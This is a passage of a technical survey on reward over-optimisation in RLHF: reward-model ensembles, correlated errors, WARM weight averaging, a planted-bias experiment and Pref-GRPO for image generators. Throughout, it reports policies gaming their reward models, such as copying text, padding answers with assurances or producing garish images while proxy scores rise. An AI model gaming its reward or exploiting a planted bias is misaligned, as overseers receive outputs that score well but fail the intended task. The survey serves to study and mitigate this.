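In the Reddit task, training against the ensemble doubled the length of the summaries. It also doubled the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post, which means the policy was copying. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and copied text, and training amplified both preferences far beyond anything in the data. The news summaries instead became shorter and dropped their numbers, since a vague sentence is hard to contradict. On this task the ensembles barely beat single models, and separate pretraining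 made little difference. The researchers suspect that a reward for factual accuracy alone leads every ensemble member to score the same easy strategy highly.

An ensemble can only flag an output on which its members differ. Members tend to differ on answers near the boundary between better and worse. Optimisation moves the policy away from that boundary into regions where none of the reward models has seen data, and there they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. If five members all add a point to an answer for being a list, the mean and the minimum both rise by a point and the variance doesn't change.

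Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, found the same weakness with evaluators from different developers. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics. The reward was the probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. With a single evaluator, accuracy climbed above 90%, then collapsed in long runs while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to pad its reasoning with assurances that its answer was the only logical conclusion.

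The researchers then averaged four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. Showing the evaluator the correct answer on 1% of the training prompts largely prevented the collapse. These evaluators were general language models answering a question and had not been trained on human choices, so the result applies to reward models only by analogy. It suggests that a little outside information can help more than adding evaluators.

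### The arithmetic of shared error

Split each member's error into a part c that all members share and a part u of its own. If every member's error has variance s² and any two members' errors have a correlation of r, the shared part has variance rs² and the private part (1 − r)s². Averaging k members leaves c untouched and shrinks the private part by a factor of k:

$$\text{Var}(\text{mean error}) = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{k}\right)$$

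If the members' errors are independent, averaging five members cuts the error variance from s² to 0.2s². If the errors have a correlation of r = 0.6, five members cut it only to 0.68s² and ten to 0.64s², and adding more members can't bring it below 0.6s². The effective number of members, defined in the previous section, is s² divided by the ensemble's variance, so five members with r = 0.6 reduce the variance as much as about 1/0.68 ≈ 1.5 independent models.

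Measured correlations between language models' errors range from about 0.2 to 0.6 across panels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. With that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%.

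Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a similar gap between seeds and pretraining in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They trained two copies of a Qwen judge that differed only in the training seed. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. By the formula, an ensemble of five members keeps 50% of a single member's variance when the correlation is 0.375, and 39% when it is 0.24.

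Independence among judges helps only if the judges are accurate enough. Hossain and colleagues found that three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, had a correlation of 0.56 and counted as only 1.4 independent judges, while five small open models counted as 2.8. Yet the majority vote of the three leading models was right on 93% of the comparisons, compared with 71% for the five small models. The effective number of independent judges can even rise as a panel gets worse. When the researchers relabelled the data so that a group of judges with the same bias failed together, the correlation among votes fell, the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, and the majority decisions became less reliable.

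### A limit on what searching can exploit

The variance formula describes an average answer, but best-of-n sampling goes looking for the answers whose errors are largest. Afrin and Shihab connected the two in August 2026. Let v be the variance of the ensemble's mean error. If that error has no heavier tails than a normal distribution, the expected loss from picking the ensemble's favourite out of n answers, compared with picking the truly best one, is at most

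$$2\sqrt{2v\log n}$$

The chosen answer's combined score must be at least as high as that of the truly best answer, so its error must exceed the best answer's by at least as much as its quality falls short. The loss therefore cannot exceed the gap between the largest and smallest errors among the n answers, which grows only with the square root of log n. Prompt offsets cancel because they apply equally to every answer.

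A similar bound, half as large, limits how far the ensemble overrates the answer it picks, ignoring any offset. With s = 1 and 32 answers, this limit is 2.63 for a single model, 2.17 for five members with a correlation of 0.6, and 2.04 for an unlimited number of such members. The five-member ensemble can choose among about 160 answers before its limit reaches that of a single model choosing among 32.

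Afrin and Shihab also proved that disagreement cannot reveal a shared error. The expected variance among the members' scores is

$$s^2\,\frac{k-1}{k}\,(1-r)$$

which depends only on the private parts. Suppose every member overrates lists by one point. The scores would be exactly the same if lists really were one point better and no member made any mistake. Since the two cases produce identical scores, no calculation on the scores can tell them apart, and this applies to the variance penalty as much as to any other rule. Only evidence from outside the ensemble can help, such as a checkable answer, which fits what Rentschler and Roberts saw when they revealed a few correct ones. Afrin and Shihab also cite work from 2022 by Gleave and Irving, whose language reward models showed only a weak link between disagreement and error. Gleave and Irving blamed this partly on the members' common pretrained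 network.

The main test was a simulation that drew qualities and errors from normal distributions for 50,000 prompts in each of 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of answers. The average loss never exceeded 12% of the bound, so the bound is safe but very loose. The simulated errors satisfy the theorem's assumptions by design, so the test checks the algebra but not whether real reward models behave the same way.

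The researchers compared one existing reward model with an ensemble of four from three model families, using each to choose among 32 answers. With one small policy, the ensemble cut the amount by which the chosen answer's score overstated its quality from 1.19 to 0.80, a 33% reduction, but cut the loss in quality against the best available answer by only 10%, from 1.80 to 1.62. With another, the overstatement fell by 46%, from 1.27 to 0.69, and the loss by 16%, from 1.72 to 1.45. The comparison changes which models are used as well as how many, so it cannot isolate the effect of ensemble size.

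That test used another reward model's score as the measure of true quality. Noise in that score can't be distinguished from an error that all the members share, since every member's error is measured against it. Two candidates for this measure had a correlation of −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so it is unclear what either of them measures. The researchers also derived a way to certify the limit from real data, but with 80 prompts it gave no useful guarantee in any of the 855 cases they tried. They estimate that a useful guarantee would take about 100,000 pairs of answers. The theorem covers a search through answers from a known source, but not full policy training, in which the policy keeps changing and the assumptions about the errors may fail.

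### Is repeated pretraining worth the price?

Once trained, both kinds of ensemble take the same compute to run, since each scores every output five times. Training a fine-tune ensemble takes one pretraining run and five fine-tuning runs, while a pretrain ensemble takes five of each, and pretraining needs far more compute than fine-tuning. In Google's best-of-n tests, the pretrain ensemble's win rate was between one and four points higher than the fine-tune ensemble's.

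The same compute could instead train one larger reward model. Five large T5 models have about 4 billion parameters in total and one XL model has 3 billion, so pretraining the five on the same amount of text should take somewhat more compute. In best-of-n, the ensemble and the single XL model did about equally well on summaries (85.0% and 85.3%), and the ensemble did better on helpful replies (79.2% to 77.9%). Under reinforcement learning with the weakest KL penalty, the ensemble scored higher on summaries (2.04 to 1.73). Among smaller models, a single large model beat an ensemble of five base models on summaries (79.2% to 72.1%) with fewer parameters.

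A developer who plans to pretrain a reward model from scratch could reasonably pretrain several medium-sized ones instead, mainly because they resist over-optimisation under reinforcement learning. But most developers start from an existing network, and separately pretrained versions of the same network are rarely available. Google published its 15 pretrained T5 networks, so developers willing to use T5 can avoid the expense of pretraining, but T5 is now an old model family.

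Building each ensemble member on a different developer's model provides separate pretraining without new pretraining runs. But the members then differ in quality and scale, and their errors still overlap, as they did across the three model families in Afrin and Shihab's test.

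## Cheaper ensembles: shared networks, low-rank adapters and averaged weights

Three full 7-billion-parameter reward models together take up about 42 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, on top of the three networks that PPO already keeps in memory. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried an ensemble of this size in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* and could not run PPO with it.

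Around the start of 2024, several groups published designs that keep only one copy of the large network. In the table, M is the number of parameters in that network, L is the number in the head, the small final layer that turns the network's output into a score, and A is the number in a low-rank adapter. The example assumes three ensemble members built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Design | Parameters stored | Example | Network runs per output | Training |
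|---|---|---|---|---|
| k full reward models | k(M + L) | 21 billion | k | k full runs |
| One network, k heads | M + kL | 7 billion + 12,000 | 1 | one full run |
| One network, k adapters | M + kL + kA | 7 billion + about 50 million | k | k adapters, usually after one full run |
| Averaged weights | M + L | 7 billion | 1 | k full runs |

### Several heads on one network

The network turns a prompt and an answer into a vector h of a few thousand numbers. The head multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the products. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, attached three heads to one network. Each comparison in the training data adjusts all three heads and the network beneath them. To score an answer, the network runs once, head i computes

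$$r_i = w_i \cdot h$$

and the reward is the lowest of the three scores.

The Stanford group used the same family of instructions as the Cambridge experiment, with a policy and reward models of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion. They ran PPO for 15 epochs to provoke over-optimisation. With a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell. The three-headed model avoided much of that fall, and its gold scores were similar to those from three full reward models. It trained for one pass through the data, while the three full models trained for three passes each, or nine in total.

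The comparison covers one model size, and the full ensemble might have done better with more members. Ahmed and colleagues stopped at three, citing Coste and colleagues as having found no gain from four or five, but Coste and colleagues had found that four members did noticeably better than three.

With several heads, the choice of rule for combining scores matters more than it does with full models. The mean of the heads' scores is

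$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i \cdot h = \bar{w} \cdot h$$

which is the score from one head whose weights are the average of the others. Under the mean rule, a many-headed reward model therefore scores exactly like an ordinary single one.

Suppose h holds only two features, accuracy and length. All three heads give accuracy a weight of 1, but their length weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. A short answer with an accuracy of 2 and a length of 1 scores 2.1, 2.3 and 2.8. A rambling answer with an accuracy of 1 and a length of 4 scores 1.4, 2.2 and 4.2. The mean score is higher for the rambling answer, at 2.6 against 2.4, and a single head with a length weight of 0.4 would give the same scores. The minimum score is higher for the short, accurate answer, at 2.1 against 1.4.

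Heads can disagree only about features that the shared network computes. If the network merged accuracy and length into one number, no set of heads could separate them. Gleave and Irving used this kind of design and found a weak link between disagreement and error. Ahmed and colleagues hypothesise that the weak link had more to do with the summarisation task than with the design, since their own data contained more open-ended questions.

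### Several adapters on one network

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain about 65,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Each member of the ensemble gets its own adapters and head.

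Adapters change the calculation inside the network, so each member produces a different h and must be run separately. This saves memory but not much computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives the memory and computation these ensembles still need as a reason to look for a measure of uncertainty that doesn't require an ensemble.

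Zhang and colleagues compared heads with adapters, using three members built on Llama-7B. Adapters alone worked badly because the network had never learned to predict rewards. They therefore trained the whole network with three heads on one set of comparisons, froze it, and then trained the adapters on a second set. GPT-4 judged how often the resulting answers beat those of a GPT-3 baseline.

In best-of-n with 50 to 200 answers, the adapters and three full reward models did equally well, and both did better than the heads. All three designs averaged their scores, so the heads amounted to a single reward model when scoring. Under PPO, the adapters did best of the designs that fitted in memory. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the adapters averaged 4.35, the heads 4.20 and the full ensemble 4.16, with error margins of 0.10 to 0.14. The researchers report these as scores for PPO-trained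 policies but also say the full ensemble could not run under PPO, so its score is best ignored.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, used five adapters and found that ordinary ones were too similar. This is partly because an adapter's matrix B starts at zero, so every adapter initially leaves the network unchanged, and training then makes only small changes.

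To remedy this, they reward adapters for being different. They stack the A matrices of all five members into one tall matrix, which has no more independent rows than a single member if the members are identical, but can have five times as many if they all differ. The number of independent rows (the rank) is hard to optimise, so the researchers instead reward a high ratio of the nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values) to a measure of the matrix's overall size. For two members with one row each, the ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and 1.41 if they are at right angles.

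The gains in reward-model accuracy were modest. On human comparisons of helpfulness, a fully fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters picked the preferred answer 68.5% of the time, compared with 71.0% for the ordinary adapters and 72.0% for the diversified ones. With a 350-million-parameter model, both kinds of adapter scored 69.7%, barely above the 69.4% for full fine-tuning. The five adapters together had 1.25% as many parameters as the larger model and 4.53% as many as the smaller one.

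The difference was clearer during policy training. Disagreement among the ordinary adapters rose sharply early on, while the KL divergence was below about 50, so it barely distinguished good outputs from the over-optimised ones that came later. Disagreement among the diversified adapters rose gradually throughout. A policy trained on the mean of the diversified adapters still over-optimised badly. Subtracting a penalty based on the standard deviation of the five scores prevented this in the summarisation test, which used a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and a 6-billion-parameter gold model.

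The experiment compared the adapters only with a single fully fine-tuned reward model, not with a full ensemble. The preference data also trained only the average of the five scores, so an individual adapter could drift as long as the others compensated. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect this freedom rather than uncertainty about an answer. The researchers acknowledge that the penalty can also discourage good answers that are unusual, and that computing the nuclear norm slows training.

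### Are cheaper members more alike?

Ensemble members that share more weights very probably share more errors, although the evidence is mostly indirect. *Helping or Herding?* found that even fully fine-tuned members share many errors when they start from the same pretrained network. Adapters also share the frozen weights, and in Zhang and colleagues' version they share a full round of reward training too. Heads share everything except the last few thousand weights. Zhang and colleagues gave each member an adapter because, they say, a shared network "may considerably limit the diversity" of the heads.

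Adding more members to these ensembles does not solve the problem of correlated errors. If the heads' errors had a correlation of 0.9 (an illustrative figure), the formula for the effective number of members would give 1.07 independent models for three heads and 1.11 for a thousand.

The measured losses are smaller than this arithmetic might suggest. Three heads roughly matched three full models in the Stanford experiment, and three adapters did so in best-of-n. This is probably because the full models also came from a single pretrained network, so they were not very independent to begin with. None of these designs can reproduce the larger benefit Google got from pretraining each member separately, because a shared network comes from only one pretraining run.

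### Averaging the weights

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, went further and merged the members before using them. The method, from Google DeepMind, has three steps:

1. Take one pretrained language model, fine-tune it on the task (here, summarising Reddit posts) and fit a head to it.
2. Fine-tune several reward models from this starting point, on the same comparisons but with different data orders, learning rates and dropout rates (dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training).
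3. Average the finished models number by number, so that each weight in the merged model is the mean of the corresponding weights.

The researchers trained ten reward models, starting some from earlier checkpoints of the first fine-tuning stage to add variety. They ranked the models by accuracy on summaries unlike those in the training data and averaged the weights of the best six. The result is one ordinary reward model that scores each output in a single forward pass.

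Averaging weights requires models with the same architecture, so that their weights correspond, and a common pretrained starting point, because networks can compute the same function with their weights arranged differently. For example, two tiny reward models might both compute accuracy minus errors. In the first, unit 1 measures accuracy and has an output weight of +1, and unit 2 measures errors and has an output weight of −1. In the second, the units are swapped. Averaging the weights gives two identical units that each measure a blend of accuracy and errors, with output weights of zero. The averaged model therefore gives every answer a score of 0, even though the two original models agree on every answer.

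Fine-tuning from a shared pretrained network avoids this because the units keep their roles and the weights move only a short way. Ramé and colleagues note that models trained from scratch cannot be averaged in this way even when they begin with the same random weights. Write $\phi_i$ for the weights of member i and $\bar{\phi}$ for their average. When the members are close together, the score changes almost linearly between them, so

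$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i r(\phi_i) \approx r(\bar{\phi}) + \nabla r(\bar{\phi}) \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (\phi_i - \bar{\phi}) = r(\bar{\phi})$$

The last step holds because the differences from an average add up to zero. The merged model approximates the mean of the ensemble's scores with a single run. It produces only one score, so it cannot supply a minimum or a variance. It also cannot combine models from different pretraining runs, the kind of ensemble that worked best in Google's earlier experiment. The method only works if the members are similar, which is a weakness in other ensembles.

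Averaging weights also gives less influence to features that few training runs learn than averaging scores does, which Ramé and colleagues explain with a simplified two-layer model. Each training run learns to use feature j with probability $p_j$. In a large ensemble, the mean score gives that feature a weight proportional to $p_j$. When the weights are averaged, both layers scale the feature by $p_j$, so its weight is proportional to $p_j^2$. For example, a sign of quality that 90% of runs learn gets 0.9 in the ensemble and 0.81 in the merged model, while a quirk that 20% of runs learn gets 0.2 and 0.04. The quirk's influence relative to the sign of quality falls from about a fifth to about a twentieth.

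To test this, the researchers swapped a quarter of the training labels. The merged model fitted fewer of the wrong labels than the ensemble that averaged scores. It was also slightly more accurate on unfamiliar summaries, generally by about a percentage point or less, but this difference mattered more once a policy began to exploit the reward.

In reinforcement learning, the gold score (from a larger, separately pretrained reward model) eventually collapsed with every reward model used for training. Averaging more models raised the peak score and delayed the collapse, but going from six to ten only delayed the collapse, possibly because the last four models were the least accurate. The best KL penalty was weaker for the merged model than for a single one, as with the Cambridge ensembles. The policy trained on six averaged models for 3,500 steps beat the policy trained on the best single model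 for 3,000 steps in 79.4% of comparisons. The language model that had labelled the training data judged these comparisons, so they would not reveal any differences between its preferences and people's.

Ramé and colleagues compared weight averaging with a full ensemble of only two models, because they lacked the compute for more. Averaging the two models' weights gave better gold scores than averaging their rewards, both in best-of-n and in reinforcement learning. How six averaged models would compare with a full ensemble of six is still an open question.

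### Merging experts inside one reward model

WARM reduces the compute needed for scoring but still needs a full training run for every member. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) gets its variety from a single run. It replaces the feed-forward block in a layer, which processes each token separately, with eight identical copies called experts. One expert handles every token and supplies 75% of the block's output. For each token, a small router chooses two, four or six of the other seven, which supply the remaining 25%.

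Training on human comparisons makes the experts differ, and the researchers then merge them back into one block. The always-active expert keeps its 75% share, and the researchers use 1,000 comparisons to decide how to divide the rest among the other seven. Averaging is possible because all eight experts start as copies of one block, and WARM relies on the same kind of shared starting point.

Fu and Xue measured the costs on TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters:

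| Reward model | Training time | Time per batch of 32 | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | about 1 hour | 382 ms | 1.00 |
| Experts, not merged | about 1.5 hours | 914 ms | 2.39 |
| Four full models | about 4 hours | 1,544 ms | 4.04 |
| Merged experts | about 2 hours | 382 ms | 1.00 |

In PPO runs of 3,000 steps, the merged model's gold score still declined after its peak but stayed well above the single model's. The versions with four and six routed experts per token generally scored higher than an ensemble of four full models, whichever of the three combination rules it used, and higher than a WARM model made from three members.

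GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, then compared the policies' answers. The policy trained with the six-expert version beat the one trained on the mean of four full models in 22.0% of comparisons, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. The four-expert policy won only 11.8% and lost 17.1%, so the outside judge did not prefer its answers despite its higher gold scores. Even the six-expert policy won only 36.4% of comparisons against the starting policy and lost 29.3%, so training as a whole had produced only a small improvement.

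Some of the baseline single reward models were also very weak. One based on a 500-million-parameter Qwen model picked the preferred answer in only 38.6% of harmlessness comparisons, which is worse than chance. The method's cost savings are well established, but its advantage over full ensembles is narrow and was measured on small models. It also depends on the 75% share. When Fu and Xue cut this to 10%, the gold score fell late in training while the proxy score rose.

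### A bias that every member learns

Ramé and colleagues warned that if every member relies on the length of a summary, the merged model will too. In their formula, a feature that every run learns has $p_j = 1$, so squaring $p_j$ leaves it at full strength, while features that only some runs learn shrink. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested such a case in *Alignment Tampering*.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was fine-tuned so that, when a prompt contained "can you", about half its answers were helpful and safe but kept mentioning "AI", and the rest were poor and did not use the word. GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a training pair. In 41% of pairs only the best answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.1% only the worst did.

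When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. A survey in which 20 people chose the best and worst answers to about 1,000 prompts showed the same pattern. But a comparison records only which answer won, so the reward model learned to reward the word along with the quality. Under PPO, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19% to 100%.

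The researchers repeated the experiment with WARM and two other robust reward models. InfoRM trains the reward model to discard information that does not help predict the preference, and RRM adds training pairs that mix in answers to other prompts. The last column shows how often each reward model scored the "AI" version higher in pairs of otherwise similar answers.

| Reward model | Highest share of answers mentioning "AI" under PPO | Policy's win rate against its starting point | Preferred the "AI" version |
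|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 100% | not compared here | 76.9% |
| WARM | 100% | above 90% | 96.8% |
| InfoRM | 59% | 64% | 87.0% |
| RRM | 67% | 70% | 62.6% |

The bias grew much faster under WARM than under the other two variants, and only WARM reached 100%. WARM also preferred answers that mention "AI" more consistently than the single model did. The average bonus for the word was about the same in both, 0.64 points for WARM and 0.61 for the single model. But WARM's scores varied much less overall, with a standard deviation of 0.97 against 1.68, so other differences between answers outweighed the bonus less often. This fits the theory that averaging removes the quirks of individual runs and keeps what they all learned. InfoRM and RRM slowed the growth of the bias, but their policies also improved much less.

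The experiment is a deliberately difficult test for WARM, because the researchers planted the link between quality and the word. They say it is unknown whether such links arise in ordinary training. However, in a best-of-n test, mixing only 5% of such pairs into an ordinary preference dataset amplified the bias about as much as the fully contaminated data did.

A more diverse ensemble trained on these comparisons would have the same problem, because the misleading pattern is in the data all its members share. Hahm and colleagues also tried four reward models that had never seen the contaminated data. Although these models preferred the version without "AI" in 70% to 87% of matched pairs, best-of-n sampling with them still increased the share of answers mentioning "AI", because the policy's better answers were the ones that contained the word.

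## Win rates in place of scores: Pref-GRPO in image generation

The ensembles described so far still use a reward score but compute it from several models, whereas Pref-GRPO drops the score. Wang and colleagues at Fudan University, Tencent and other Chinese institutions designed it for image generators, where people can see over-optimisation in the pictures.

### Oversaturated and darkened images

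An image generator such as FLUX.1-dev, an open model with 12 billion parameters, starts from random noise and removes it over a few dozen steps. The same starting noise normally leads to the same picture, so a training algorithm has no alternatives to choose between. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, two methods from 2025, add a little fresh noise at every step, which gives each step a probability that GRPO can raise or lower. GRPO computes the reward only from the finished picture and assigns the same advantage to every step that led to it.

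Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev in this way against HPSv2, a pointwise reward model that predicts which images people prefer. The score rose steeply, but from about step 160 the images got worse, with heavily oversaturated colours, while the score kept rising. They also trained against UnifiedReward, a single model for assessing several kinds of vision task, which Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*. With this model the images got worse more slowly and drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

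*Step Back to Move Forward* (2026), from another team, reports similar faults with DanceGRPO. Training on HPSv2.1 produced abnormal lighting, exaggerated highlights and too much local contrast, while training on PickScore, a different pointwise model, produced darker tones and blurry boundaries. Each reward model therefore seems to have its own visual biases, which training exaggerates.

### The "illusory advantage"

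Wang and colleagues blame GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, σ. The images in a group start from the same noise and tend to look alike, so a pointwise reward model gives them nearly equal scores and σ is tiny. Dividing by it turns trivial gaps into large advantages, which the researchers call illusory. They treat σ as a constant for each group, take it outside the gradient and get

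$$\|\nabla J\| \propto \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

where the left-hand side is the size of the update. On this account, the closer the scores are, the harder the policy chases differences that mean nothing, and the more it exploits the reward model's biases.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with four pictures of a porcelain fox racing a terracotta rabbit along the Great Wall. HPSv2 scored them 0.3457, 0.3530, 0.3496 and 0.3494. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.0026 turns the 0.0073 gap between the highest and lowest scores into a gap of 2.83 between those pictures' advantages.

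### How Pref-GRPO computes a reward

Pref-GRPO changes only the reward and leaves the rest of GRPO alone. Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy generates a group of G images for a prompt. In the experiments G was 8.
2. A pairwise preference model looks at every pair of images in the group and picks the better one.
3. Each image's reward is its win rate against the other G − 1 images:

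$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}(x_i \succ x_j)$$

Here $\mathbb{1}(x_i \succ x_j)$ is 1 if the model prefers image i to image j, and 0 otherwise.

4. GRPO turns the win rates into advantages and updates the policy as usual.

In the fox and rabbit example, the pairwise model gave the four pictures win rates of 0, 0.67, 1 and 0.33. The table compares the resulting advantages with those from HPSv2. The middle columns add a case that the example leaves out, in which HPSv2's scores are turned into win rates.

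| Image | HPSv2 score | Advantage | Win rate by HPSv2 score | Advantage | Win rate by pairwise model | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3457 | −1.44 | 0 | −1.34 | 0 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 0.3530 | 1.39 | 1 | 1.34 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.3496 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 1 | 1.34 |
| 4 | 0.3494 | −0.01 | 0.33 | −0.45 | 0.33 | −0.45 |

### Testing the account by arithmetic

Win rates hardly shrink the supposedly inflated advantages. The largest gap in the example falls from 2.83 to 2.68, about 5%.

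This happens because dividing by the standard deviation always produces advantages with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, whatever the rewards. In any group of four, the largest gap between two advantages must lie between 2 and 2.83 unless all the rewards are equal. The gap for the HPSv2 scores is about 2.83 because two of them are in the middle and the other two are about equally far above and below. It would be the same if the scores were a hundred times further apart.

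When scores bunch together, their distances from the mean shrink in proportion to σ, so the ratio of the two keeps its usual size. The 1/σ formula is misleading here because closer scores would produce larger updates only if those distances stayed the same while σ shrank.

*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which scores of 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 produce advantages of −1.342, −0.447, 0.447 and 1.342. Scores of 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369, which are ten times closer together, produce the same advantages, as do win rates of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. If a group's scores are evenly spaced, converting them to win rates doesn't change the advantages.

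A narrower version of the complaint is still valid, because normalisation gives a group of near-ties as much influence on the policy as a group with a clear winner. Sun and colleagues call this miscalibration. They show that GRPO multiplies each group's advantages by 1/σ compared with an unnormalised reward, and so overweights the least informative groups. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) makes the same point about language models, using an example in which a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 get the same advantages after normalisation.

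This matters for over-optimisation because a bias most easily decides the order when images are nearly tied. If eight images are about equally good, a slight bias towards strong colour can determine which one ranks first. Random errors in the scores largely cancel over thousands of groups, but this bias pushes the policy in the same direction every time.

Win rates do not reduce the influence of near-ties, because the pairwise model has to name a winner even when two images are equally good. If it in effect chose at random for all 28 pairs in a group of eight images, the win rates would typically have a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with 0.33 for a consistent ranking. The smaller spread would be a hint that the model could not tell the images apart, but dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference in spread.

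Wang and colleagues also plot the standard deviation of each kind of reward during training, and treat the larger spread of win rates as a benefit. But the formula produces that spread, because any consistent ranking of eight images gives win rates with a standard deviation of 0.33, however similar the images are. HPSv2 scores lie near 0.35 and UnifiedReward scores near 3, so differences between their spread and that of win rates largely reflect the different scales. The same problem affects their suggestion that HPSv2 led to reward hacking sooner than UnifiedReward because its scores have a smaller standard deviation. Multiplying every HPSv2 score by ten would raise the standard deviation tenfold and leave every advantage unchanged.

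### What the conversion does change

Converting scores to win rates discards the size of the gaps between the scores. In the example, images 3 and 4 differ by 0.0002 in HPSv2 score and by 0.08 in advantage. After conversion, their advantages differ by 0.89, eleven times as much. For two images in the middle of a group, win rates therefore magnify a trivial difference more than scores do, whereas the theory of illusory advantage implies that they should magnify it less.

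The effect reverses when one image scores far above the rest. Suppose seven images score 3.20, 3.21 and so on up to 3.26, and an eighth scores 3.60, perhaps because it is dark in a way the reward model scores highly. Normalised scores give the eighth image an advantage of 2.62 and every other image a negative advantage, including the second best at −0.13. Win rates give the eighth image 1.53, the maximum in a consistent ranking of eight, and the second best 1.09. The policy still learns to make images like the eighth, but less strongly, and it also learns from the other good images.

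This cap could plausibly slow reward hacking, since an image that exploits a quirk of the reward model may well score far above the others it is compared with. But the cap cannot reverse the direction of training, because the image with the highest score still wins all its comparisons.

The choice of judge makes the largest difference in the example. HPSv2 ranks image 2 first whether or not its scores are converted. The pairwise model ranks image 3 first, which raises that image's advantage from 0.07 to 1.34. Pref-GRPO therefore changes both the form of the reward and the model that supplies it.

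Win rates also make training harder to monitor. Each comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average win rate in a group is always 0.5. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses how GRPO behaves when an image's reward depends on the rest of its group. Training on win rates still changes the policy, but it cannot raise the group's average reward because the images compete in a zero-sum game. The average reward stays flat whether the images improve or get worse, so developers need another measure of quality. Wang and colleagues tracked UnifiedReward's scores for this purpose during Pref-GRPO training, without using them as a reward. The scores rose more gradually than when the policy trained on them directly.

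### The experiment on FLUX.1-dev

The base model was FLUX.1-dev, and the pairwise judge was UnifiedReward-Think, which writes out its reasoning before it picks an image. Training used 64 Nvidia H20 GPUs, 5,000 prompts and groups of eight images. Each image took 25 denoising steps. Using 16 steps instead lowered the final benchmark score by about 1.3 points, and using 30 made almost no difference.

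The main test was UniGenBench, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It has 600 prompts, each with one to five specific requirements, such as a facial expression, a hand gesture or the position of an object. The policy generates four images per prompt, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether each image meets each requirement. The overall score is the average of the pass rates in ten categories.

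The table adds two older benchmarks from other groups, GenEval and T2I-CompBench, which also test whether images match their prompts.

| Reward during training | UniGenBench | GenEval | T2I-CompBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX.1-dev) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 48.17 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 46.77 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.81 | 64.85 | 49.18 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.62 | 67.28 | 50.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | not reported |
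| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 51.85 |

Training on HPSv2 alone made the model worse on all three benchmarks. The largest fall on UniGenBench was in style, from 83.90 to 75.20, which would be expected if every picture drifted towards the same garish colours.

The third row of the table is a small ensemble whose members, unlike those in earlier sections, judge different things. It combines HPSv2 with CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a text. Adding CLIP repaired the damage from HPSv2 and reduced the oversaturation without removing it, but the resulting model scored only half a point above the untrained model on UniGenBench. Sun and colleagues cite separate work that also found only limited protection from combining several reward functions.

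Adding CLIP scores to Pref-GRPO raised its UniGenBench score from 69.46 to 70.02 and its GenEval score from 70.53 to 71.26. But it lowered the scores from all four models that Wang and colleagues used to measure image quality. They saw no reward hacking with the combined reward and suggest that the win rates restrain the CLIP score.

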